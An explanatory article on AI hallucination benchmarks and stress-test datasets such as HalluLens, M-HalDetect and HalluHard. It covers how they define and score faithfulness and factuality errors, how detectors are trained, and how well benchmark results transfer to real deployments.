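# Hallucination benchmarks and stress-test datasets: what they measure and whether their results hold in real deployments

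## What a hallucination benchmark is

A hallucination benchmark is a set of test questions, images or documents, with a scoring rule, for measuring how often an AI model makes statements that are false or unsupported by its source. The models tested are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Both write fluently even when they have no basis for what they write, so a wrong statement usually looks like the correct ones around it. A benchmark score may not predict how often a system will make such errors in real use, and the word "hallucination" itself is part of what makes this hard to judge.

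### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

In its broad sense, a hallucination is output presented as fact that is either false or unsupported by the source the model was meant to rely on. The definition covers both because the word's meaning has changed over time. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that image researchers were using the word by 2000 for a desirable effect, in which a program adds plausible detail as it enlarges a blurry picture. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces its use for text to machine translation, where it meant a translation detached from the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to statements that the summarised article did not support. It came to cover factual errors too once models began answering questions without a source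 document.

Two narrower terms distinguish these meanings. Faithfulness, which some authors call groundedness, is whether the given document, image or cited source supports the output. Factuality is whether the output is true of the world, whatever the model was given. A sentence usually passes or fails both tests, but it can pass one and fail the other.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give an example of a true but unfaithful detail. They gave several models a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One model's summary mentioned the "2016 London mayoral election". The election was indeed in 2016, but the article never gives the year, so the model must have got it from somewhere else. (The same summary also called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and had him running for Labour,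 which is wrong by any standard.)

A stunt by the BBC reporter Thomas Germain is an example of the opposite case, in which a model faithfully copies a false statement. According to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026), Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, citing a South Dakota championship. He made it all up and ranked himself first. Germain told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google's AI search and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Those answers would pass a test of faithfulness, because they matched the page, but fail a test of factuality.

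How much the difference matters in practice depends on how often unsupported additions are true. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check each summary of 500 articles. More than 70% of the one-sentence summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the details that models had added from outside the article were wrong. Those models are long obsolete, so the percentages are out of date. Maynez and colleagues still argued that true additions are acceptable when they improve a summary, which seems right for a sports report but much less so for a contract.

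Liu and colleagues want benchmark designers to settle such questions openly. In their example, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street", is asked where Holmes lives, and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries would probably call that a hallucination, but someone who works on general question answering probably wouldn't. Under their proposal, a designer specifies a reference world (what counts as true), a view (how much of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source wins when two disagree). The scorer then splits the output into atomic claims (single checkable statements) and marks each one true, false or unknown. An output hallucinates if any claim is false. The designer still has to decide what the reference world includes. If it is the BBC article alone, "2016" is marked unknown, which this scheme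 doesn't automatically treat as a hallucination, though Maynez and colleagues would.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Many benchmarks also divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, but authors define these terms differently. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents information in the source, and extrinsic if it adds information the source doesn't contain.

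*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built largely at Meta, redefines both terms. Under its definitions, an intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, the text the user supplied. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it. If a document states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and a user asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination, even though the Olympics were in Paris. If a user asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop, and the model describes its unique collection of novels, the hallucination is extrinsic. The "2016" in the Goldsmith summary, extrinsic under the older definition, would be intrinsic under this one because the input does not support it.

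More contentiously, Bang and colleagues exclude factual error from their definition of hallucination altogether. Their example is a model whose training data stops in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo. The answer is wrong, since Paris had hosted the Games by then, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it agrees with what the model learned. The broad definition does count it. They make this distinction because the remedies differ. A model can avoid inventing things by abstaining (declining to answer, or admitting that it doesn't know), whereas outdated knowledge calls for fresh documents. The distinction is useful to developers, but the user still gets a wrong answer, and anyone estimating errors in a finished product will want such answers counted.

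In practice, outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by assuming that most advanced models have been trained on Wikipedia, and by inventing names that no model can have read about.

### Testing models and testing detectors

Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide hallucination benchmarks into those that measure how much models hallucinate and those that measure how well detection methods work. In the first kind, a model answers new prompts and is scored on its answers. In the second, a detector, which is a separate model or method, tries to find errors in existing text, usually text whose errors people have already labelled.

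A detector's score doesn't show how often any chatbot hallucinates. The share of hallucinated sentences in a detector dataset is also a poor guide, because it depends on which models wrote the text and how the builders chose it. M-HalDetect, a collection of labelled image descriptions that Scale AI produced in 2023, is mainly for training and testing detectors, but readers can easily mistake its error percentages for a measurement of AI models in general.

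The two kinds depend on each other. Chen and colleagues explain that detectors make it practical to score long free-form answers in model tests, and that labelled benchmarks supply the data for building detectors. A model's published hallucination rate can therefore leave out hallucinations that the detector misses.

### What the datasets contain

Test items come in two formats. A closed-ended item offers a fixed set of answers, such as "yes" or "no" to whether a picture contains a bicycle. An open-ended item lets the model write freely, for instance by describing the picture or answering a question in a paragraph. A computer can score closed-ended items by simple matching, but *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that some models lean towards "yes", or towards one position in a list of options, whatever the question. Open-ended items avoid that bias and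 are closer to ordinary use, but a person or a program has to judge the answers. Some benchmarks come in both formats. TruthfulQA, a widely used set of 817 questions, has a multiple-choice version and a written-answer version, so a "TruthfulQA score" is ambiguous unless the version is given.

Whatever the format, the dataset needs source material, prompts, reference answers or labels, and a scoring rule. PreciseWikiQA, the short-answer part of HalluLens, shows how these parts fit together.

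- **Source material.** Bang and colleagues start from 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages. They sort the pages into ten bands by how central each is in Wikipedia's web of links, a rough stand-in for how often a model will have met the subject in training, and draw 500 pages from each band.
- **Prompts.** A language model reads one section of each page and writes a question that the section can answer, such as who relieved General MacArthur in April 1951.
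- **Reference answers.** In a separate step the model answers its own question from the same section. The pipeline throws out any question whose answer runs past ten words. On a subset that the researchers checked, 97.2% of these reference answers were correct.
- **Scoring rule.** Another language model acts as judge. It first decides whether the tested model declined to answer, and if not, whether the answer is correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Incorrect and unverifiable answers both count as hallucinations, and the hallucination rate is their share of the attempted answers only, one of several denominators in use. The judge's own accuracy was about 96% on each decision.

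The pipeline generates 5,000 new questions for each evaluation, so that models cannot have memorised them. A few percent of the reference answers are wrong, and the judging adds a few percent more error, so a gap of a point or two between models is probably weak evidence of a real difference.

In a stress test, unlike other benchmarks, the builders choose items because they expect models to fail on them. Another part of HalluLens does this by asking only about things that don't exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial settings in which researchers can change one condition and hold the rest fixed. For example, a model looking for a configuration file might answer correctly from a full directory listing but invent a file path from a partial one. Tests like these are good at showing what triggers an error. They are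 not designed to estimate how common the error is in ordinary use, where people seldom ask about things that don't exist.

A pilot by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, suggests that a stress test doesn't always give the worst score. NIST tested AI applications in three ways: with a pre-defined set of prompts, with people trying to make the application fail (red teaming), and with people using it roughly as they would in real life (field testing). It scored each for risk from 0 to 10.

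| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that must avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Fixed prompts made the travel planner look much safer than it was in realistic use, and made the meal planner look much worse. These numbers are rough because the fixed set had only five prompts for travel and eight for meals, and the scores mix factual errors with other failings such as unhelpful answers. Scores from the two tests with human participants also include the participants' opinions. NIST warns against comparing applications with each other. Still, the highest score for each application came from a different kind of test.

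### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have long had names for the ways a test can go wrong, and AI researchers have borrowed them. Reliability is whether a test gives the same result when someone repeats or rewords it. Validity is whether it measures what its makers say it measures, for the use someone wants to make of the score. A multiple-choice test can be perfectly repeatable and still mostly record a model's fondness for option A. (Both words have a second life in AI. The researchers behind Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) write about the reliability of AI agents, a property of the system and not of the test, and NIST's pilot uses "validity" for how well an application's output met the requirements of its intended use.)

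Yan and colleagues turn these ideas into numbers for benchmarks of vision-language models. For reliability they run a benchmark twice on the same models, once with the original wording both times and once with a reworded version, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S, S')}{\sigma_S\,\sigma_{S'}}$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the models' scores in the two runs, and the $\sigma$ terms are their standard deviations. A value of 1 means that the two sets of scores would fall on a rising straight line if plotted against each other, but the scores themselves can still differ. For example, if three models hallucinate at 5, 10 and 15% in one run and at 10, 20 and 30% in the next, the correlation is exactly 1 even though every rate has doubled.

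Yan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity. Content validity means that the items are correct and on topic, which they measure as the share of sampled items that pass a manual check. Criterion validity means that the score agrees with a trusted measure, in this case human grading. Because the graders read the models' responses to the benchmark's own items, good agreement shows that the automatic scorer grades much as a person would. It doesn't show whether the items resemble anything a real user would ask.

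That last point is called external validity, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) defines as whether results under test conditions generalise to real-world conditions. Benchmark builders have paid it little attention. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks on all subjects. Of the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so these figures are approximate, but only large errors would change the conclusion.

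### Three questions about transfer

A test result transfers if it also holds in deployment, where real people send a system real requests. A benchmark produces several kinds of result, and one may transfer when another doesn't, so asking whether the benchmark as a whole transfers is too vague to answer.

A benchmark's hallucination rate carries over to real use if, for example, a model that hallucinates in 5% of its test answers also does so in about 5% of its answers to customers. Anyone estimating the harm or cost of errors needs the rate to carry over. This is the hardest requirement for a benchmark to meet, because the test would have to match real use in difficulty, subject matter and what counts as an error.

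A benchmark can be wrong about how often systems hallucinate in real use and still rank them correctly, which is enough for a buyer choosing between two products. The ranking could hold if real questions were easier than test questions for every system by about the same amount. It could fail if, for example, one product performed poorly on long documents and the test had none.

A benchmark can show engineers what to fix if the kinds of failure it finds also occur in deployment, even if it doesn't predict how often users will encounter them. For example, it might show that a model invents details about things that don't exist, or misreads the colours of objects in photographs.

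## How M-HalDetect was built and what its authors found

M-HalDetect is a set of 16,000 photograph descriptions, all written by the same AI model, in which people have labelled the phrases that are wrong. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), three researchers at the data-labelling company Scale AI, built it and described it in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*. Earlier tests of vision-language models had mostly looked for objects that weren't in the picture. The researchers also wanted to catch false details about real objects, such as the wrong colour, and false relations between objects, such as a dog described as under a bench when it is on top. They used the labels to train hallucination detectors and to retrain the model that had written the descriptions.

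### Collecting the descriptions

The photographs come from Common Objects in Context (COCO), a public collection of everyday scenes. Gunjal and colleagues took 4,000 images, about a tenth of COCO's 2014 validation set. They avoided the training set because vision-language models had often learned from it and might repeat text they had already seen.

The researchers generated the descriptions with InstructBLIP, one of the best vision-language models at the time. For each photograph, they picked a request at random from a list and sampled four responses at temperature 1.0, which means the model drew each word at random in proportion to its probability. The 12,800 descriptions of 3,200 photographs form the training set, and the 3,200 descriptions of the other 800 photographs form the development set. There is no separate test set. Gunjal and colleagues used the same 800 photographs to compare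 several ways of training their detectors and to report accuracy, so the reported accuracy is probably slightly too high.

The researchers first took short requests, such as "What are the key elements in this picture?", from InstructBLIP's training data. The responses were too similar, so they added longer requests that ask for colours, shapes, textures, objects and "any people present", and sometimes the mood of the scene. In one published example, InstructBLIP describes a street full of pedestrians, then adds that no people "are specifically mentioned in the image", although they can be seen in the crowd. The request's mention of people probably prompted this odd sentence.

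*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) counts about 14,000 sentences in M-HalDetect's development set, averaging 18 words each. The descriptions are therefore fairly long, at four or five sentences, or roughly 80 words, each.

### Labelling the phrases

Annotators divided each description into phrases and labeled each phrase Accurate, Inaccurate, Analysis or Unsure. A phrase is Accurate if the objects it mentions are in the picture and it describes them correctly. It is Inaccurate if an object is missing or described incorrectly. Analysis covers interpretation that can't be verified from the picture, such as a remark that a scene captures the "hustle and bustle" of a city, though annotators marked implausible interpretations as Inaccurate. They used Unsure only as a last resort.

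Ten annotators did the labelling after passing a training course with at least 85% accuracy on example tasks. When a sentence contained many phrases, they could leave a few words unmarked, and unmarked words count as Accurate. Most of these were punctuation, connecting words, or openings such as "The image features". Errors that annotators overlooked also count as Accurate, so the rule can only lower the measured hallucination rate.

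Two of the researchers independently labelled the descriptions of ten images to see how far they agreed. They disagreed on some words, especially on whether a word was Accurate or Inaccurate. One cause was that some people mark only the wrong detail, while others mark the whole phrase. If a 50-word description mentions "a tall blue vase" and the vase is green, marking only "blue" gives an error rate of 2%, while marking all four words gives 8%. Gunjal and colleagues expected such disagreements to limit the accuracy of any detector trained on the labels.

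### From labels to a hallucination rate

When Gunjal and colleagues report a hallucination rate, the unit is the word:

$$H = \frac{W_{\text{inaccurate}}}{W_{\text{total}} - W_{\text{analysis}}}$$

For example, a four-sentence description might contain 60 words, of which 12 are labeled Analysis and 6, all in the same sentence, are labeled Inaccurate. The word-level error rate is 6 / (60 − 12), or 12.5%, while the sentence-level rate is 1 / 4, or 25%.

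M-HalDetect counts words when people evaluate a model's output, but it trains its main detectors on whole sentences. To turn phrase labels into sentence labels, it treats a sentence as Inaccurate if any phrase in it is Inaccurate or Unsure. The paper's justification is that few sentences are only partly wrong.

The formula leaves out Analysis because otherwise a model could lower its error rate by adding unhelpful comments about the atmosphere. It still doesn't penalize vagueness, so a model that wrote only "This is a street" for every street photograph would have an error rate of 0%.

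### Detectors trained on the labels

Gunjal and colleagues built the detectors from InstructBLIP itself, replacing its final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that predicts a label. They call the result a reward model, the usual name for a model that scores another model's output. Given a photograph and a description, it labels each sentence at the sentence's last token (a word or piece of a word).

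They trained versions with two classes, which count Analysis as Accurate, and versions with three, which treat Analysis as its own class. They also trained versions that judge phrases instead of sentences. Accuracy on the development set was as follows:

| What the detector judges | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| Phrases marked out by annotators | 83.9% | 77.2% |

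The phrase-level figures are an upper bound because the detector was given the start and end of each phrase. New text doesn't come with those boundaries, so only the sentence-level detectors were usable in the later experiments. The three-class detector scored lower than the two-class one mainly because its task is harder. When the researchers merged its Accurate and Analysis predictions, it did about as well as the two-class detector.

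More labels of the same kind would probably not have helped much. A detector trained on half the data had an F1 score of 73.9%, compared with 74.1% when trained on all of it. F1 combines the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Disagreement among annotators may partly explain the small gain.

### Two ways to reduce hallucination

The first method, best-of-*n* selection, leaves the model unchanged. InstructBLIP writes *n* descriptions of a picture, the detector scores each one, and the system keeps the best. For a description with $S$ sentences, the score is

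$$-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log p_s$$

where $p_s$ is the detector's estimated probability that sentence $s$ contains no hallucination. Zero is perfect. InstructBLIP's ordinary output scored 0.97, equivalent to a probability of about 38% per sentence, and the best of 64 scored 0.26, or about 77%. That improvement is no surprise, since the system picks whichever description has the best score. Whether people also find fewer errors is a separate matter.

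Gunjal and colleagues used the three-class detector for this because the two-class version gave very high scores to Analysis, and so would have favoured descriptions full of subjective comment.

The second method changes the model itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a standard way to train a language model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely and the other less so. M-HalDetect has no such pairs, but it does have good and bad phrases within each response. The researchers therefore devised a fine-grained version, FDPO, with this loss, which training tries to minimise:

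$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta k)\right], \qquad k = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the phrase is preferred}\\ -r & \text{if it is dispreferred}\end{cases}$$

$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $y$ is a phrase and $x$ is everything before it, including the picture. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives the phrase, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the original model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in $r$. At the start the two models are identical, so $r$ is 0 and the loss on every phrase is about 0.69. If training makes a phrase 7.4 times as likely, $r$ rises to 2. The loss then falls to 0.31 if the phrase was Accurate, but rises to 1.31 if it was Inaccurate.

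Training ignored Analysis phrases in one variant and discouraged them, along with Inaccurate phrases, in the other.

### Results on 50 photographs

For the final evaluation, Gunjal and colleagues labelled the models' descriptions of 50 new COCO photographs under the same instructions. They also used the detector they had trained on InstructBLIP's errors for best-of-16 selection with two other vision-language models, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl. They report the share of truthful content, which is one minus the hallucination rate. The last two columns below are calculated from that share.

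| Model and method | Truthful content | Hallucination rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, unchanged | 0.71 | 29% | |
| FDPO, ignoring Analysis, temperature 0 | 0.83 | 17% | 41% |
| FDPO, ignoring Analysis, temperature 1 | 0.75 | 25% | 14% |
| Best of 16 | 0.82 | 18% | 38% |
| Best of 64 | 0.87 | 13% | 55% |
| LLaVA, unchanged | 0.805 | 19.5% | |
| LLaVA, best of 16 | 0.834 | 16.6% | 15% |
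| mPLUG-Owl, unchanged | 0.476 | 52.4% | |
| mPLUG-Owl, best of 16 | 0.707 | 29.3% | 44% |

Gunjal and colleagues give the reduction for mPLUG-Owl as 57% in the abstract, but as 44% in the table. The detector's scores for mPLUG-Owl improved by 53%, which doesn't match the abstract's figure either. The abstract's other three reductions (41%, 55% and 15%) match the table, and 44% is the better number to quote.

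Fifty photographs is a small sample, and the researchers give no margins of error. If the rate varied from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is only a guess, the margin of error on each average would be between five and six points. The gains from FDPO at temperature 0 and from best-of-64 are much larger than that. LLaVA's three-point gain and the one-point gap between FDPO and best-of-16 could easily be due to chance.

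Discouraging Analysis backfired. The share of truthful content was 0.70 at temperature 0, no better than before training, and 0.58 at temperature 1. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a subjective remark, a model trained to avoid the remark may keep writing after it has run out of accurate things to describe.

Hallucination rates also vary widely between samples from the same unchanged model. When the researchers kept the *worst* of 64 descriptions, 47% of the counted words were wrong, compared with 13% for the best. A model's single hallucination rate is an average over very different outputs, and it depends on the sampling settings. Best-of-64 takes advantage of this variation but requires generating 64 descriptions for every one the user sees, which Gunjal and colleagues call "prohibitively slow" for real-world use.

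They also found that the detector's scores correlated strongly with human judgement across all these conditions. However, the detector doesn't always rank systems correctly. It scored unchanged LLaVA (0.38) as better than FDPO-trained InstructBLIP at temperature 0 (0.48), while the human labels put InstructBLIP slightly ahead. The researchers recommend such a detector for cheap early comparisons during development, but say it is not a robust replacement for human annotators.

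### How far the results reach

All of the labelled text in M-HalDetect comes from InstructBLIP, a model released in 2023, writing long descriptions of everyday photographs. The dataset has no medical scans, charts or scanned invoices, and no follow-up questions from a user. The abstract reports that about 30% of InstructBLIP's text is hallucinated, but this figure was measured only on these descriptions.

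Even among models of the same age, the task affects the ranking. On POPE, a test of yes/no questions about objects, InstructBLIP had the lowest hallucination rate of the recent models. When asked for full descriptions, it did clearly worse than LLaVA. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this may be because LLaVA's developers had trained it specifically to write such descriptions.

M-HalDetect is demanding because the descriptions are long, not because the photographs were chosen or altered to mislead a model. To write a long description, a model has to go beyond the obvious subject of the picture and describe colours, positions and background objects. Consistent with this, Saito and colleagues found that in newer models' captions the first sentence, usually a general overview, had the fewest errors, and the second to fourth tended to have the most. A product that writes one-line captions would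 probably hallucinate less than its M-HalDetect results suggest, even with the same model and photographs.

The dataset's double purpose causes a different problem, because a developer can train a detector on one part and report its score on another. In *HalluScope*, for instance, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) include M-HalDetect among eight sources of training data and then test their detectors on 500 items from it. They removed any images, questions or answers that appeared in both, which guards against memorisation. The training and test items still share a style of photograph and request, so the score is weak evidence of how well a detector handles unfamiliar material.

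Gunjal and colleagues noticed "hints of overfitting" in some responses after training, which had become slightly more generic and possibly less precise. Their formula gives no credit for detail, so it doesn't measure this loss, and some of the measured improvement may have come from less detailed descriptions. They propose that later work also reward informativeness.

### What later datasets changed

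Four later datasets address some of these limits. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) and *MHALO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) label errors by type and at the token level. HalDec-Bench (Saito and colleagues) and VisionHall, introduced in *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026), cover many more source models.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the errors | Types of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-HalDetect | 16,000 descriptions | One model | None |
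| HalLoc | 155,953 samples | Inserted by GPT-4 | 4 |
| MHALO | 2,155 items | Two older labelled sets, altered maths solutions and 155 newly labelled items | 12 |
| HalDec-Bench | About 104,000 sentences | 15 models | 8 |
| VisionHall | 6,854 descriptions, plus 20,000 synthetic ones | 12 models; the synthetic errors inserted by o3-mini | 6 |

HalLoc reaches its large size by inserting errors into correct text. Park and colleagues first assembled wrong answers to questions about pictures. Some were real mistakes by vision-language models, and others were modelled on known biases. For example, if a picture contains a glass window and a shelf, a plausible mistake is "glass shelf". GPT-4 then worked the wrong answers into the text. Human checkers agreed that 91% of the sampled errors were false, so roughly 9% of the labels are wrong.

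Scores on HalLoc depend heavily on the task. The detectors that Park and colleagues trained reached an F1 of 0.95 on short answers, 0.91 on single sentences and 0.71 on captions averaging 58 words. About 91% of the words in the short answers are hallucinated, so a detector that flagged every word would also score about 0.95. Captions are a much better test because only 5% of their words are wrong. Jin and colleagues later found that GPT-5.5 located 75.7% of the errors planted in the captions.

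Wada and colleagues object that M-HalDetect's labels are too coarse and come with no corrections. In their own dataset, VisionHall, 211 annotators marked errors in real model output, and the synthetic part pairs each planted error with its correction. Their system, ZINA, reached an F1 of 45.2% at finding and classifying the errors, compared with 29.4% for GPT-4o. Both systems had a detailed human description of each picture to check against, which a deployed product wouldn't have. GPT-4o still scored 27.0% with the description but no picture, so for GPT-4o, at least, the test seems to have been largely a comparison of two texts.

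MHALO reuses 500 items from M-HalDetect, which makes it possible to follow progress on the original material. Cai and colleagues ask a detector to mark the exact words that are wrong. A marked span counts as a match if it overlaps a human-marked span by at least half, measured as the tokens they share divided by all the tokens in either. The score is

$$F1_{\text{IoU}} = \frac{2 \times \text{matches}}{\text{spans marked by the detector} + \text{spans marked by people}}$$

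In their example, a model lists "a cup, a spoon, and a plate", and people mark "cup" and "plate" as wrong. A detector that marks only "a plate" gets one match, because people also marked one of those two words. It scores 2 / (1 + 2), or 67%.

The best general-purpose model that Cai and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, averaged 40.6% across MHALO. HaloDet-4B, a small model they trained to detect hallucinations, averaged 53.8% and scored 47.1% on the M-HalDetect items. Jin and colleagues couldn't obtain HaloDet-4B, so they retrained it from the published method on a different base model, and their version scored only 24.7% on those items. They also adjusted the metric, but GPT-4o scored about 32% to 33% on those items in both papers, so the adjustment probably isn't the main cause of the drop, and a detector's published score may not hold when the base model changes.

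Newer general models still do poorly on the M-HalDetect items. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Gemini-3-Pro scored 41.6% and GPT-5 scored 31.8%, slightly below GPT-4o. Some of the shortfall may come from the measurement, since annotators disagree about where an error begins and ends. The $F1_{\text{IoU}}$ score had a correlation of only 0.60 with human ratings of the detector's work on these items.

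Detecting which *sentences* are wrong is easier, and HalDec-Bench directly compares old and new errors at that level. Saito and colleagues collected captions from ten vision-language models, and pictures from five image generators with the prompts used to make them. Human annotators judged every sentence. They found errors in 26.6% of sentences from ShareGPT's 2023 captioning model, 7.6% from Gemini-3-Pro and 6.5% from GPT-5.

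A detector's AUROC is the probability that it rates a random hallucinated sentence as more suspect than a random correct one. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-5-mini scored 85.4 on M-HalDetect, 69.7 on newer captions by GPT-4o and 64.1 on newer captions by GPT-5. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes tend to be subtler.

M-HalDetect also did little to separate good detectors from weaker ones. Four detectors scored between 81.7 and 85.4 on it, but between 67.6 and 81.5 on the ShareGPT captions. Qwen-2.5 was slightly ahead of Llama-4 on M-HalDetect but seven points behind it on the ShareGPT captions. Someone who chose a detector by its M-HalDetect score could easily have picked the worse one for other models' output.

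Gemini-3-Pro was the best detector on average, at 79.8, but it scored 54.2 on its own captions, barely above chance. No detector exceeded 62.2 on them. The scores on these captions are less reliable than the others because the set contains only about 190 incorrect sentences from Gemini-3-Pro. Saito and colleagues also checked 539 sentences from across the dataset and found that 3% were mislabelled. That matters little when a quarter of the sentences contain errors, but when only 7.6% do, mislabelled sentences could partly explain the low scores.

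## Test conditions chosen to provoke hallucination

M-HalDetect is hard mainly because its descriptions are long, whereas stress tests are made hard deliberately, for example with questions about obscure research papers or things that don't exist. One reason to choose such conditions is that the best models now make so few errors on many older tests that their scores barely differ.

### Why builders look for harder items

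*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how little room for improvement remains on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one indisputable answer each. GPT-5 Thinking with web search gets 95.1% of them right. Roughly 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so even a perfect model would score only about 97%.

LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics, has the same problem. Without web access, GPT-5 Thinking had hallucination rates of 1.1% and 1.4% on the two parts of LongFact and 3.7% on FActScore, a test based on biographies, according to OpenAI's measurements. With browsing turned on, the rates were 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0%. These tests can still separate weak models from strong ones (another model in the no-browsing comparison had a rate of 37.7% on FActScore), but they are much less useful for choosing among the best.

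Vectara, a company that ranks models by how faithfully they summarise documents, replaced its leaderboard's dataset with a harder one after models bunched together at the top.

Fan and colleagues responded by building HalluHard, released in February 2026. GPT-5 Thinking, which had a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact, averaged 64.8% on HalluHard without web access. The difference comes partly from harder tasks and partly from a much stricter definition of an error.

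### Conditions that provoke errors

A false-premise question assumes something untrue, such as asking what colour a dog's collar is when the dog has no collar. A model can name a colour or point out the mistake. Naming a colour is probably easier, because in the model's training text, questions are followed by answers far more often than by objections. HaloQuest, a 2024 set of questions about pictures, includes many false-premise questions, along with some that the picture doesn't contain enough information to answer. False-premise questions are fairly easy to write, since the author only has to ask about something that isn't there, and fairly easy to score, since any answer that accepts the premise is wrong.

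In questions about invented things, the false premise is that the thing exists. HalluLens created some of its names by mixing real ones and made up others from scratch. Fan and colleagues wrote similar questions for a side experiment. One describes Mount Everbriar as a glaciated peak in the foothills of the Alps, then asks how high it is and which country's national park it is in. The mountain does not exist, but the details make it sound real.

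Rarely documented facts are difficult for a different reason. A model trained on text about thousands of papers learns what a citation looks like and which journals publish on which subjects, so it can produce a convincing reference for a paper that barely appears in its training data. To measure how obscure a subject is, HalluLens uses a page's position in Wikipedia's web of links, and HalluHard uses a paper's citation count. Both measures are approximate, and Fan and colleagues note that what counts as niche depends on each model's training data and its cutoff date.

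Errors can spread in long conversations. A chatbot normally receives the whole conversation each time it answers, including its own earlier mistakes, and nothing marks those mistakes as less trustworthy. To test this, benchmark builders usually have a second language model play the user, because scripted follow-up questions might not fit what the tested model has just said.

Code requires exact names, but a model may guess one that sounds right and doesn't exist. For example, it may call `pandas.read_jsonl` because it knows that pandas, a popular Python data library, has functions for reading many kinds of file. Such guesses are more likely with less common programming languages and specialised packages. One HalluHard question asks for five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, a way for computers in a cluster to pass updates to one another. A model that knows only three may invent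 two more to meet the request.

Clinical hallucination tests plant a false or ambiguous detail in a patient's case. For example, a case might report the result of a blood test that doesn't exist, and a model that interprets the result has hallucinated. Omar and colleagues (2025) used planted details to test models giving clinical decision support, and called them "adversarial hallucination attacks". Lu, Liu and colleagues built MHB, a medical benchmark of adversarial items that covers multi-turn conversations and the analysis of clinical case reports. Planted errors are a plausible test condition because real medical records also contain mistakes. But every case in such a test may contain a planted detail, so the error rate can't be applied to a hospital's ordinary notes without knowing how many of them contain a false or ambiguous detail.

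### How HalluHard works

HalluHard combines several of these conditions. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in coding. Experts in the field reviewed all of them.

- **Law.** Most questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. A language model wrote another 50 in the style of past California bar exams, and a law student checked them.
- **Research.** GPT-5-mini wrote the questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half the papers have between 5 and 30 citations, and half have more than 1,000.
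- **Medicine.** GPT-5-mini wrote exam-style questions from published clinical guidelines, such as those of NICE, the body that issues guidance for the health service in England.
- **Coding.** The questions ask for programs or packages in Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

After the tested model answers, a language model acting as the user reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question. It asks another after the second answer, so each conversation has three answers. The follow-up questions depend on the tested model's earlier answers, so they differ from model to model. This is realistic but makes the models slightly harder to compare.

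Outside coding, every question tells the model to support factual claims with citations in the text. This gives the judge something definite to check, but it also makes the test much harder. Many of the opening questions aren't obscure. One asks how survival analysis, a standard set of statistical methods, handles incomplete observations. Plenty of models could explain that correctly, but it is much harder to back each sentence with a real paper that supports it, especially from memory.

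The judge, a system built around GPT-5-mini, works in four steps. It first extracts claims that cite a source and attribute some content to it. It then searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds, and opens promising pages and PDFs. Next, it selects the most relevant passages from them, capped at about 1,500 words. Finally, it determines whether the reference is real and correctly described, and whether the source supports the claim. If the evidence is insufficient, a model that can search the web directly makes the decision instead.

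Opening the sources lets the judge catch errors that wouldn't show up in a search engine's short previews. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation correctly identifies a real paper, but that paper requires answers that don't change over time.

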